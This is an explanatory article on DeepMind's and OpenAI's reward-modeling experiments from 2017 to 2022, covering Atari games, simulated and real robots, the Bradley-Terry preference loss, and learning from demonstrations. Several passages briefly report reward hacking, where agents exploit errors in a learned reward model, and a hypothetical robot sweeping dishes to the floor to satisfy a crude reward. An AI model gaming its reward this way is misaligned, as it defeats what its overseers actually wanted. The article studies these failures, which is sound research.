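# DeepMind's reward-modeling experiments, from Atari to interactive agents (2017–2022)

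## What is reward modeling, and why was it first tested on games?

Reward modeling is a method for training AI systems on human judgments instead of an objective written by a programmer. People watch samples of a system's behavior and judge them. A neural network learns from those judgments to score any behavior, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to earn higher scores. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, tried this on Atari video games (with OpenAI), a real robot arm, and characters in a simulated house. The method is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of language models adopted it during the same years.

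### Learning to drive from a score

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. For example, in the Atari driving game Enduro, the player tries to overtake as many cars as possible. About fifteen times a second, the computer player, or *agent*, receives an observation (here, the last four frames of the screen) and responds with an action such as steering left. The agent's *policy*, in this case a neural network, chooses actions based on observations. After each action, the game returns a number called the *reward*. Overtaking cars raises the score, which gives the agent a positive reward.

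At the start the agent presses buttons more or less at random. When it receives a reward, the learning algorithm changes the policy to make the actions that led up to it more likely. The aim is a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a γ of 0.99 for Atari, so a car overtaken ten seconds from now counts about a fifth as much as one overtaken immediately. The agent isn't told how to drive, so it has to find out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. This is hard in Enduro because random driving seldom gets past another car.

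Learning this way takes a lot of practice. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained each agent for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed.

### Goals that people recognize but cannot specify

All of this requires a scoring rule. The designers of Enduro supplied one, but most tasks outside games don't have one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be calculated from camera pixels and joint angles, and it is not clear what formula would define "clean". If a programmer wrote a rough substitute that rewarded a bare tabletop, the robot might learn to sweep the dishes onto the floor. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022)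 gives the example of a simple request to set a cup down near someone. People can word and fulfill even this request in many ways, the color of the cup doesn't matter, and "near" has no fixed meaning in centimeters.

People can easily tell whether the cup ended up in the right place. Reward modeling is meant for tasks like this, where success is easier to recognize than to specify. Enduro becomes such a task if the car should stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. The built-in score is then the wrong objective, but a person can see from a one- or two-second clip whether the car is keeping level. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to do this with about 1,300 human comparisons of clips. It stayed almost exactly even with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. They also taught a simulated one-legged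 robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

A person can also convey a goal without a formula by demonstrating the task for the agent to imitate. This requires someone who can perform the task, and few people could steer a many-jointed robot with a non-human body through a backflip. Ibarz and colleagues add that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it copies. A person could instead hand out rewards directly while the agent practices, but this is not feasible with 900 hours of practice per game.

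### Learning what to do, and learning how

The *reward model* replaces the person for nearly all of those hours. It is a neural network trained on human judgments to output a reward. In the Atari experiments, it received the same four frames as the policy and returned one number. People watched two clips side by side and picked the better one, and the network learned to assign rewards that would account for their choices.

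Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe three processes that run in parallel. The agent plays and tries to collect as much reward as it can from the reward model. From time to time, the system shows a person two clips of recent play, and the person chooses between them. The reward model trains on these choices, and its updated rewards go back to the agent.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the design as a split between learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, and learning how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning does. Most obviously, this split saves people time. At their largest budget, Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,800 comparisons per run, each between two clips of 25 steps. People therefore judged at most 340,000 steps of behavior, or about 0.7 percent of the agent's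 experience, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest. People also need to judge only outcomes, while the agent works out which actions produced them. The two parts can also be changed separately. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm with one of a very different type but kept the same method for learning the reward.

Keeping the reward model separate from the agent also helps when the agent behaves badly. The reward model may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to get high reward from a good model, and these faults need different fixes. The design's weakness is that the agent maximizes the model's output and has no other information about what people wanted. Wherever the model overrates a behavior, the agent can exploit the error, which is known as reward hacking.

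### Why hide a score that already exists?

An agent can learn to play an Atari game without a reward model because the game already provides a score. Researchers chose these games because they could hide the score from the agent and use it to measure how well the agent played.

To hide the score from the agent, both Atari teams blacked out the part of the screen that showed it, since a network could otherwise learn to read the reward off the display. Christiano and colleagues also covered the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in Beamrider. If play stops whenever the character dies, the agent can also learn something about the goal from when it stops. The agents therefore received no signal when they lost a life or when an episode ended, and experienced each game as one continuous stretch of play.

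Because the score is hidden from the agent, researchers can use it to check the results. They can compare the agent's final score with that of an ordinary agent trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues made this comparison and aimed only to come close to the ordinary agent's score. Researchers can also check the reward model separately. Ibarz and colleagues added up the learned reward and the true score over the same stretches of play and plotted one against the other. If the two agree perfectly, apart from scale and starting point, all the points lie on a straight line. Researchers can't make such a plot for the egg or the cup.

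The hidden score also lets researchers replace the human with a short program that reports which of two clips earned more points, or that they tied. These answers are called *synthetic labels*. They save little money on a single training run, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But experiments need many runs. In their main comparison, Ibarz and colleagues tested three ways of using preference labels, with four label budgets, on nine games, three times each, for a total of 324 runs and roughly a million comparisons. At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors had needed in 2017, people would have spent something like 900 to 1,500 hours making choices that the program makes at once. In the 2017 Atari results, each curve for synthetic labels averages three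 runs, while each curve for human labels shows only one.

Synthetic labels also help diagnose failures. They are computed from the game's score, so they always agree with it, and if an agent trained on them still plays badly, human labeling error cannot be the reason.

Games' built-in scores also limit what these experiments can establish. The experiments test reward modeling where a programmed reward was already available, and mostly with a labeler that never misreads a clip. Real people may also want something other than points. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeler penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not. When Christiano and colleagues trained behaviors the score doesn't measure, the backflips and the level driving, they had no score to check the results against. They gave the feedback themselves and published videos for others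 to judge. Games were a sensible place to start, since a method that failed there would probably not be worth trying on a robot, but success on them is weak evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to score.

### The 2018 agenda

In November 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed a research agenda for extending reward modeling from games to real-world tasks, and eventually to tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, where already trained agents would help with the judging (recursive reward modeling). The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. In support, they note that most humans learn what others want, and that neural networks can learn fuzzy concepts, such as what distinguishes a cat from a dog, from enough labeled examples. The second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.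 They compare this to computer science problems that take very long to solve but whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. They concede exceptions, since judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it unless an explanation comes with it. They name five challenges: the amount of feedback, the need for a reward model that stays accurate in situations the agent has not yet visited, reward hacking, outcomes too harmful to happen even once, and a "reward-result gap", in which the agent fails to do what even a correct reward asks for. They caution that success is not guaranteed and that the agenda is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, but a list of questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales.

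### Who did the experiments

The main experiments, and the two papers that prepared the last of them, came out in this order:

- **June 2017.** Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, train agents from comparisons of clips on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks.
- **November 2018.** Ibarz and colleagues, again from both companies, add human demonstrations and move to nine Atari games. The agenda appears in the same month.
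- **September 2019.** Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, teach a real robot arm to lift and stack objects. People draw a curve of the robot's progress over each video, and the reward model learns from the curves.
- **December 2020.** Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, build agents that follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated playroom. The agents learn by imitating people, without a reward model trained on human feedback.
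- **December 2021.** *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) extends the imitation approach to a house with several rooms and leaves learning from human rewards for later.
- **November 2022.** Abramson and colleagues train the agents in the house on a reward model learned from people's marks of progress and regress.

Separate groups worked on the games, the robots and the simulated house, rather than one team carrying out a single plan in stages. The 2022 paper shares no author with the 2018 Atari paper, and the robot experiments had no authors from either the games group or the simulated-house group. The 2022 paper cites both Atari papers and the robot paper, but not the agenda. Jan Leike, who worked on both Atari papers and led the agenda, had moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

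The groups knew one another. Leike and colleagues thank Serkan Cabi, the first author of the robot paper, for feedback on the agenda, along with Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap, who led the work on the house. The acknowledgments in the 2020 playroom paper include Leike, for discussions. But that paper sets out a separate research program, aimed at agents that perceive, move and talk, and mentions learning from human feedback as a later step. The series is therefore a single reward-modeling "program" only in hindsight. That teams with different aims found the basic method useful counts in its favor. The series offers less support for the agenda, because nobody worked through its five challenges one by one, and the later experiments bear on them only where the teams' own goals happened to involve them.

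## How can a network learn a reward from comparisons of short clips?

When someone prefers one clip of Enduro to another, the choice covers 50 steps of play and comes without a reason, but the agent needs a reward after every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore treated each choice as evidence about hidden per-step rewards. Earlier researchers had used the same idea, mostly on small problems where they could describe behavior with a few hand-picked features. The 2017 experiments applied it to raw Atari screens and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

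### One training run, step by step

An Atari run starts with an untrained policy that presses buttons at random. People compare 500 pairs of clips cut from this play, and the reward model makes 200 passes over their labels before the agent starts to learn. Without this pretraining, the agent might learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model and never unlearn it.

From then on, the agent plays, people compare clips and the reward model trains at the same time, with no step held up until another finishes.

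The reward for the same move can therefore change during training. Christiano and colleagues chose A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, two reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle such changes. Both learn only from the agent's recent behavior, so they soon stop using outdated rewards.

An Atari clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. For each pair of clips, the labeler could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Atari, the researchers asked them to play the game for five minutes and then pick the clip in which "better things happen". In Pong, that meant knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle and not letting it past one's own. Contractors were told to ignore how the agent had reached the situation in the clip, so a more advanced level or more remaining lives did not count in a clip's favor.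 The two clips almost never started from the same situation, which made some comparisons awkward.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose the model's rewards for the steps of clip 1 add up to R₁, and those for clip 2 add up to R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

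For example, let R₁ be 1.2 and R₂ be 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, so the probability is 3.32 / 4.54, or about 0.731. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

The reward model trains by reducing a *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

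loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all labeled pairs. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. In the example, the loss is then −ln 0.708, or about 0.35. If the person picked clip 2 instead, it is −ln 0.292, or about 1.23. Training changes the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the total. A vote for clip 1 pushes R₁ up and R₂ down. A vote for clip 2 does the opposite, and pushes more than twice as hard because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

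The allowance for random answers limits how much a mistaken answer can affect training. Suppose R₁ exceeds R₂ by 10, and the contractor hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the loss for that label is 10, and training would distort the network's rewards to reduce it. With the allowance, the model gives every answer a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

A single label compares only the clips' total rewards, so it can't show which of the 25 steps was the good one. But the network tends to give similar rewards to similar screens, so many labels together can narrow down which steps were good. In Pong, the labeler usually prefers clips where the ball gets past the opponent to clips of ordinary rallying. The rallying looks much the same in both, so the easiest way to fit the labels is to assign the extra reward to the screens where the ball passes the paddle.

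The labels also don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding a constant to every step changes both clips' sums equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the rewards to an average of zero, and they also rescale them to a fixed spread (a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari). In Atari, this let them keep the reinforcement learning settings that already worked with the real score.

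### Do people really add up rewards?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is often wrong. Suppose each step through a maze gives a reward of −1. A two-step clip of an agent walking toward the exit totals −2, and so does one of an agent walking away. The formula therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, but most would surely prefer the one where the agent heads for the exit.

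Knox and colleagues propose that people judge behavior by *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned on this assumption also produced policies that fit people's preferences better.

This objection probably applies less to the 2017 experiments than to many others, because the contractors had instructions to judge only events within the clip. But people don't always follow instructions exactly. In Enduro, contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, even if the car in the clip never got past. This departure from the formula's assumption helped the agent.

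Regret is also harder to work with, because computing it requires estimating the best possible behavior under each new version of the reward model. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains the most common assumption and is still appealing for its simplicity.

The Bradley-Terry model also became the usual way to train reward models for language models, and it still is, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt, which avoids the problem of different starting points. The reward model usually gives a whole answer one score, so it doesn't have to divide credit among steps.

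### Ties, disagreement and the timing of labels

When a person calls a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.5. In the example with sums of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss for a tie is about 0.79. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two sums are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

Ties are common with synthetic labels in games where points are rare, since both clips often contain none. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority and still carried useful information. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) later tested ties with simulated teachers in *B-Pref*. On a difficult task, walking with a four-legged robot, agents did better when the teacher could call ties or skip pairs in which neither clip showed much good behavior than when it always had to pick a winner.

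With only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, a network can memorize them instead of learning what people want. Christiano and colleagues used several defenses:

- They trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. Each trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so that some labels appeared more than once and others not at all.
- They kept back about 37 percent of the data to check each model. A penalty on large weights became stronger or weaker to keep the loss on this unseen data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.
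- In some tasks, including Atari, they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

The system also used the three models to choose which clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

The rate of labeling fell during training. In Atari, the rate after T frames was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), so it had halved by frame 5 million and dropped to a tenth by frame 45 million. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy at the start. The agent needs a decent reward model early, but it also needs some labels later, when it reaches situations nobody has judged yet. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that the many old labels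 would not outweigh the new ones.

The exact labeling schedule may not matter much. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared falling, constant and rising labeling rates with the same total number of labels, and in most tasks found no big gain from a falling or rising rate over a constant one.

### Results on eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target with an arm, and moving simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper, a "cheetah" and an "ant". Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large forces, because a person can't see forces in a video. As in Atari, the end of an episode could have revealed the goal, so they replaced ending the episode after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

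With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well in all eight tasks as agents trained on the real reward, although their training was less stable and their results varied more. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. This is surprising, since the labels contain no information that the real reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent got encouragement earlier. In the conference version, they add two other possible explanations: small changes in the relative size of rewards, and the bonus the algorithm gives for varied actions. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

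These tasks are a fairly easy test of the reward model. The real rewards are simple functions of positions, distances and speeds, with no terms beyond squares, and the researchers acknowledge that a simpler model could have learned them. They used a neural network so that the same method would work for goals without a simple formula. The results from human feedback come from one run per task, and in two tasks an author did the labeling because time was short.

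### Results on seven Atari games

The Atari reward model had to work from four screen images at a time, which amount to about 28,000 numbers. People gave 5,500 labels per game. The results were much more mixed than for the robots:

| Game | What counts as good play | Compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships without getting shot | Equal or close, with 3,300 synthetic labels |
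| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent | Equal or close, with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers, keep enough air | Close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower |
| Qbert | Change the color of blocks, avoid enemies and edges | Close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower; with human labels, the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships without getting shot | Worse, though the agent often passed the first level |
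| Breakout | Break blocks without losing the ball | Worse, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Pass other cars | Better with human labels; hard to learn with synthetic ones |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system did not work at all on a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. This is hard to reconcile with Breakout scores of 20 to 50, unless they meant the run with human labels.

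The learned rewards captured more than the moments when points appear. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows videos of the games with a bar for the predicted approval of a human judge. In Seaquest, the prediction reflected the submarine's oxygen, and in Pong and Breakout it anticipated rewards. These are selected videos, not measurements, but they are consistent with the suggestion that a learned reward can guide an agent earlier than the score does.

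### Backflips and other new behaviors

OpenAI reported that Hopper, a one-legged robot, practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time while learning to do backflips. Its 900 comparisons, each between two 1.5-second clips, cover about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1 percent of the practice.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and several speeds. The robot did flip, but they judged the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from comparisons. This is one example, judged by the people who had built the competing method. It is still a useful check on the claim that some goals are easier to recognize than to specify, because the researchers managed to specify a backflip but had more trouble specifying a good-looking one.

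In the other demonstrations, a simulated cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars in 4 million frames, compared with 50 million steps for the main Atari runs. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves, so these results do not show that outsiders could teach the same behaviors. An independent reproduction, the code release *learning from human preferences*, does include an agent that learned the same Enduro behavior from human preferences.

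The number of comparisons needed depended heavily on the rest of the system. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons instead of 900. Their agent first explored without any feedback, which gave people more varied clips to judge. It also reused all its past experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changed. The authors again judged the clips themselves.

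### Which design choices mattered?

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels. When they collected all the labels at the start, agents performed badly because they learned to exploit the reward model. The other tests varied the length of clips, whether labels were comparisons or scores, and how the method chose pairs.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and would have needed many more comparisons to catch up. Longer clips taught the model more per comparison but less per frame. The practical goal is for the model to learn as much as possible per minute of a person's time. People needed a while just to understand a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for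 which this was true, which led to one to two seconds.

Later work supports the use of clips, though not any particular length. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated teacher 300 comparisons on a running task. Agents trained with clips of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but then leveled off, while those trained with 50-step clips kept improving. But a simulated teacher judges long clips as quickly as short ones, so the experiment doesn't account for the extra time people need to judge longer clips, which is why Christiano and colleagues kept theirs short.

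The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring them. To test whether comparisons are also easier for the network to learn from, they trained a reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip, which a program supplied. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because rewards varied widely in size. In Atari, the system reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed that difficulty, and neither method was consistently better.

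Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, cast more doubt on whether comparisons are better for the network. In ten environments, they simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, corrections and descriptions. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments. But the simulated ratings came from the true reward, with at most some random noise added. A person's standards can drift over an afternoon, which causes a different kind of error and was the original reason for avoiding scores. The case for comparisons therefore rests mostly on what people find easy, which neither experiment measured.

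In some tasks, asking people about the pairs of clips on which the three reward models disagreed gave worse results than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation. Ideally, the system would choose the comparison expected to improve the agent most, but the models can disagree about a pair even when comparing its clips wouldn't help the agent improve.

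Later results give somewhat more support for choosing uncertain pairs. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues found that it helped on the difficult four-legged walking task, but not on simpler ones. The *B-Pref* tests showed the same advantage on the four-legged robot, even though the uncertain pairs led to more ties. Adikari and colleagues saw only a modest gain on their running task, much smaller than the effect of clip length. Picking pairs at random seems a reasonable default, though cleverer selection may be worth the effort on hard tasks.

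### What did the feedback cost?

Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, for a total of 275,000 steps. The agent played 50 million steps, so people judged at most 0.55 percent of them. Their abstract on the conference website gives a figure of about 0.1 percent. That would be only 1,000 comparisons in a run of this length, so it does not describe the Atari runs with human labels.

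Each run cost about $36 in labor and $25 in computing, so the researchers concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the number of labels, for example, would cut the total cost from $61 to $43, and even with free labels, computing would still cost $25.

Leike and colleagues were less optimistic about the same experiments, writing that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. The two views are compatible because the $36 labor cost depends on the task. It is based on minimum-wage workers who can judge a clip in three to five seconds after a few minutes of practice. If each comparison took an expert ten minutes, 5,000 of them would take more than 800 hours, and labor would cost far more than computing.

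## What did human demonstrations add to preferences in Atari?

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first points by reaching a golden key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this requires climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and on to a platform, climbing down another ladder, jumping past an enemy and climbing one more ladder. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key. People who compare clips of its play see a character wandering around or dying in the first room, so they have little reason to prefer either clip.

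Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave the agent recordings of an expert player before asking anyone to compare clips. They then measured how much the recordings and the preference labels each added to the other.

### Too little to compare, and too little information

The key in Montezuma's Revenge is about 100 steps from the start (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018, *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*). With 18 possible actions at each step, there are 18¹⁰⁰ ways to play those steps, or more than 10¹²⁵. Many of them lead to the key, but they are too small a fraction for random play to find one. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent that received the real score still had 0 points after 200 million frames.

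A learned reward makes this problem worse. An agent trained on the real score gets a reward the first time it stumbles on the key. With a reward model, someone must also see that moment and label it, but people see less than 1 percent of the agent's play, so a single success will most likely go unlabeled.

Preferences also convey information slowly, even when the clips are worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels per hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so an hour of choices carries at most 750 bits. Some labels carry much less, such as a tie that anyone could have predicted, and the researchers put the actual figure at a few hundred bits per hour.

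A person playing Atari chooses among 18 actions about 15 times a second, which could carry up to about 225,000 bits an hour (15 × 3,600 × log₂ 18). The true figure is much lower, because a player walking left usually keeps walking left. Still, an agent can learn things from a few minutes of expert play that would take a very large number of comparisons to convey. The recordings don't directly show which parts of that play mattered, but preference labels can provide this information.

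### The training protocol

Before the agent starts learning from its own play, it goes through a long preparation:

1. An expert plays the game. Ibarz and colleagues reused recordings of an expert game tester, with three to nine episodes per game. At 15 steps a second, they last from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert.
2. The agent trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random values, so the agent mainly learns to copy the expert. Researchers call this behavioral cloning: training a policy to predict the actions people took.
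3. The agent plays, and an annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from this play.
4. In one version of the experiment, a program adds 1,000 automatic labels, which rank clips of the expert above clips of the agent.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
6. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the trained reward model.

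The first round of pretraining gives the annotator something better than random play to judge. The second round is needed because part of the agent's training depends on rewards, which were noise in the first round.

The main training then consists of 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stays fixed during a round. After each round, the system picks random pairs of clips from the agent's latest play, the annotator labels them, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. With the full budget of 6,800 labels, the annotator provides about 50 labels after an early round and 5 after a late one. Real people labeled clips less often, about once every six hours, or every 12 rounds.

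The reward model was simpler than in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues used one network instead of averaging three, and kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000. They also tried choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this worked no better than random selection and slowed training.

### How the agent learns from demonstrations

The agent uses DQfD, the algorithm from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). In Q-learning, a network estimates the value of each possible action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value.

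Training reduces a loss with four parts:

- The one-step loss makes values consistent over time. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best next action. If stepping onto a ladder has a value of 5 and earns nothing, but the best action from there has a value of 6, training moves the 5 toward 5.94.
- The multi-step loss does the same over several steps at once (three in the 2018 experiments), so that a reward affects the values of earlier actions sooner.
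- The margin loss applies only to demonstrations. It pushes the value of the expert's action above the value of every other action by a fixed margin.
- As in the reward model, a penalty on large weights limits memorization.

The margin loss for one step is:

max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, and m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0 and walking left a value of 1.5. Jumping leads by only 0.5, so the loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0, or 0.5, and training widens the gap until it reaches 1.

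Hester and colleagues explain that copying needs a separate loss because the expert tries only a few of the possible actions in each situation. The recordings contain no evidence about the rest, so the network's values for them are arbitrary. If one of these values happens to be high, the one-step loss spreads it to earlier actions, and nothing in the recordings corrects it. The margin loss keeps the values of untried actions below the value of the expert's action. When the researchers removed this loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the multi-step loss lowered the early scores nearly as much.

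The agent stores its last million steps and draws training batches from them. The demonstrations stay in this memory permanently, and the agent samples them more often than their share of it. In the version by Ibarz and colleagues, the memory contains no rewards. The current reward model calculates them each time the agent draws a batch, so the agent never trains on outdated rewards. The 2017 experiments also avoided outdated rewards, by using algorithms that learn only from recent play.

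### Labels that cost nobody any time

A program makes the automatic labels by matching each clip in the first 500 pairs with a random demonstration clip and recording the demonstration clip as better. This triples the number of labels at the start without taking more of the annotator's time.

Many of these automatic labels disagree with the game score. If the expert spends 1.7 seconds walking down a corridor, neither clip in the pair earns points, so a label computed from the score would be a tie. But the labels probably help because they don't follow the score so closely. They train the reward model to rate screens the expert visits above screens where a beginner gets stuck, which rewards the agent for moving toward the key before it has ever found one.

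Later researchers used the same idea in other settings. The Minecraft method *DIP-RL* (2023) adds comparisons between demonstrations and agent clips because early comparisons usually involve only clearly bad behavior. Metz and colleagues also turned simulated demonstrations into preferences, and found that ranking them above random behavior worked better than ranking them above mediocre play. This result supports using early clips as the less preferred clips in comparisons, as in Atari.

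### Nine games and four setups

Ibarz and colleagues kept six games from the 2017 experiments: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest. They left out Space Invaders because there were no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents without demonstrations explore them poorly.

The experiments compared four setups: imitation alone, preferences alone, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with both preferences and automatic labels. Each setup with preferences was run with budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and its agents trained for 50 million steps. At 750 labels an hour, the largest budget takes about nine hours and the smallest an hour and a half. Nearly all the labels were synthetic. Human contractors labeled clips only for demonstrations with preferences, at the two largest budgets, and in most games their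 labels led to results similar to or worse than those with synthetic labels.

### Preferences against imitation

In their results section, Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in eight games, all except Private Eye, and did so under every condition tested in six of them. The abstract reports only seven wins. The discussion also gives seven, for about 1,000 comparisons, so the abstract's figure may cover only wins with the smallest comparison budget.

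Imitation is a weak baseline in most of these games. When Hester and colleagues trained agents only to predict the expert's actions, the agents did worse than the expert in all 42 games tested. In Montezuma's Revenge they averaged 576 points, while the expert never scored below 32,300. In most games the network could not fully predict the expert's actions even on the recordings it had trained on. One possible reason is that people use information missing from the four frames the agent sees, such as what happened a minute ago.

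In Private Eye, by contrast, imitation alone reached 43,048 points, slightly more than the 42,457 of an agent that had both the demonstrations and the true score. Adding preferences to the demonstrations seriously hurt performance, except when the system also used automatic labels. Most pairs of clips in this game contain no points, so ordinary labels give the reward model little to learn from, and a poor reward can pull the agent away from behavior it has already copied. The automatic labels probably prevented this by rewarding the expert's route.

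### Why demonstrations decided the exploration games

Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels they had. In Hero, extra labels didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. Demonstrations also helped greatly in Qbert, where an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label budget did better than one with six times as many labels but no demonstrations.

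*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. It lists Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as hard games with rare rewards, and Qbert as a hard game with frequent ones. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) adds that a player may need thousands of actions to earn the first positive reward in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

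Demonstrations also helped agents trained on the true game score. In experiments by Hester and colleagues, they raised the average score from 0.1 to 4,638 in Montezuma's Revenge, from 154 to 42,457 in Private Eye, and from 22,290 to 105,929 in Hero. The main obstacle in the first two games was therefore reaching the rewards at all, and a better reward model would not have removed it.

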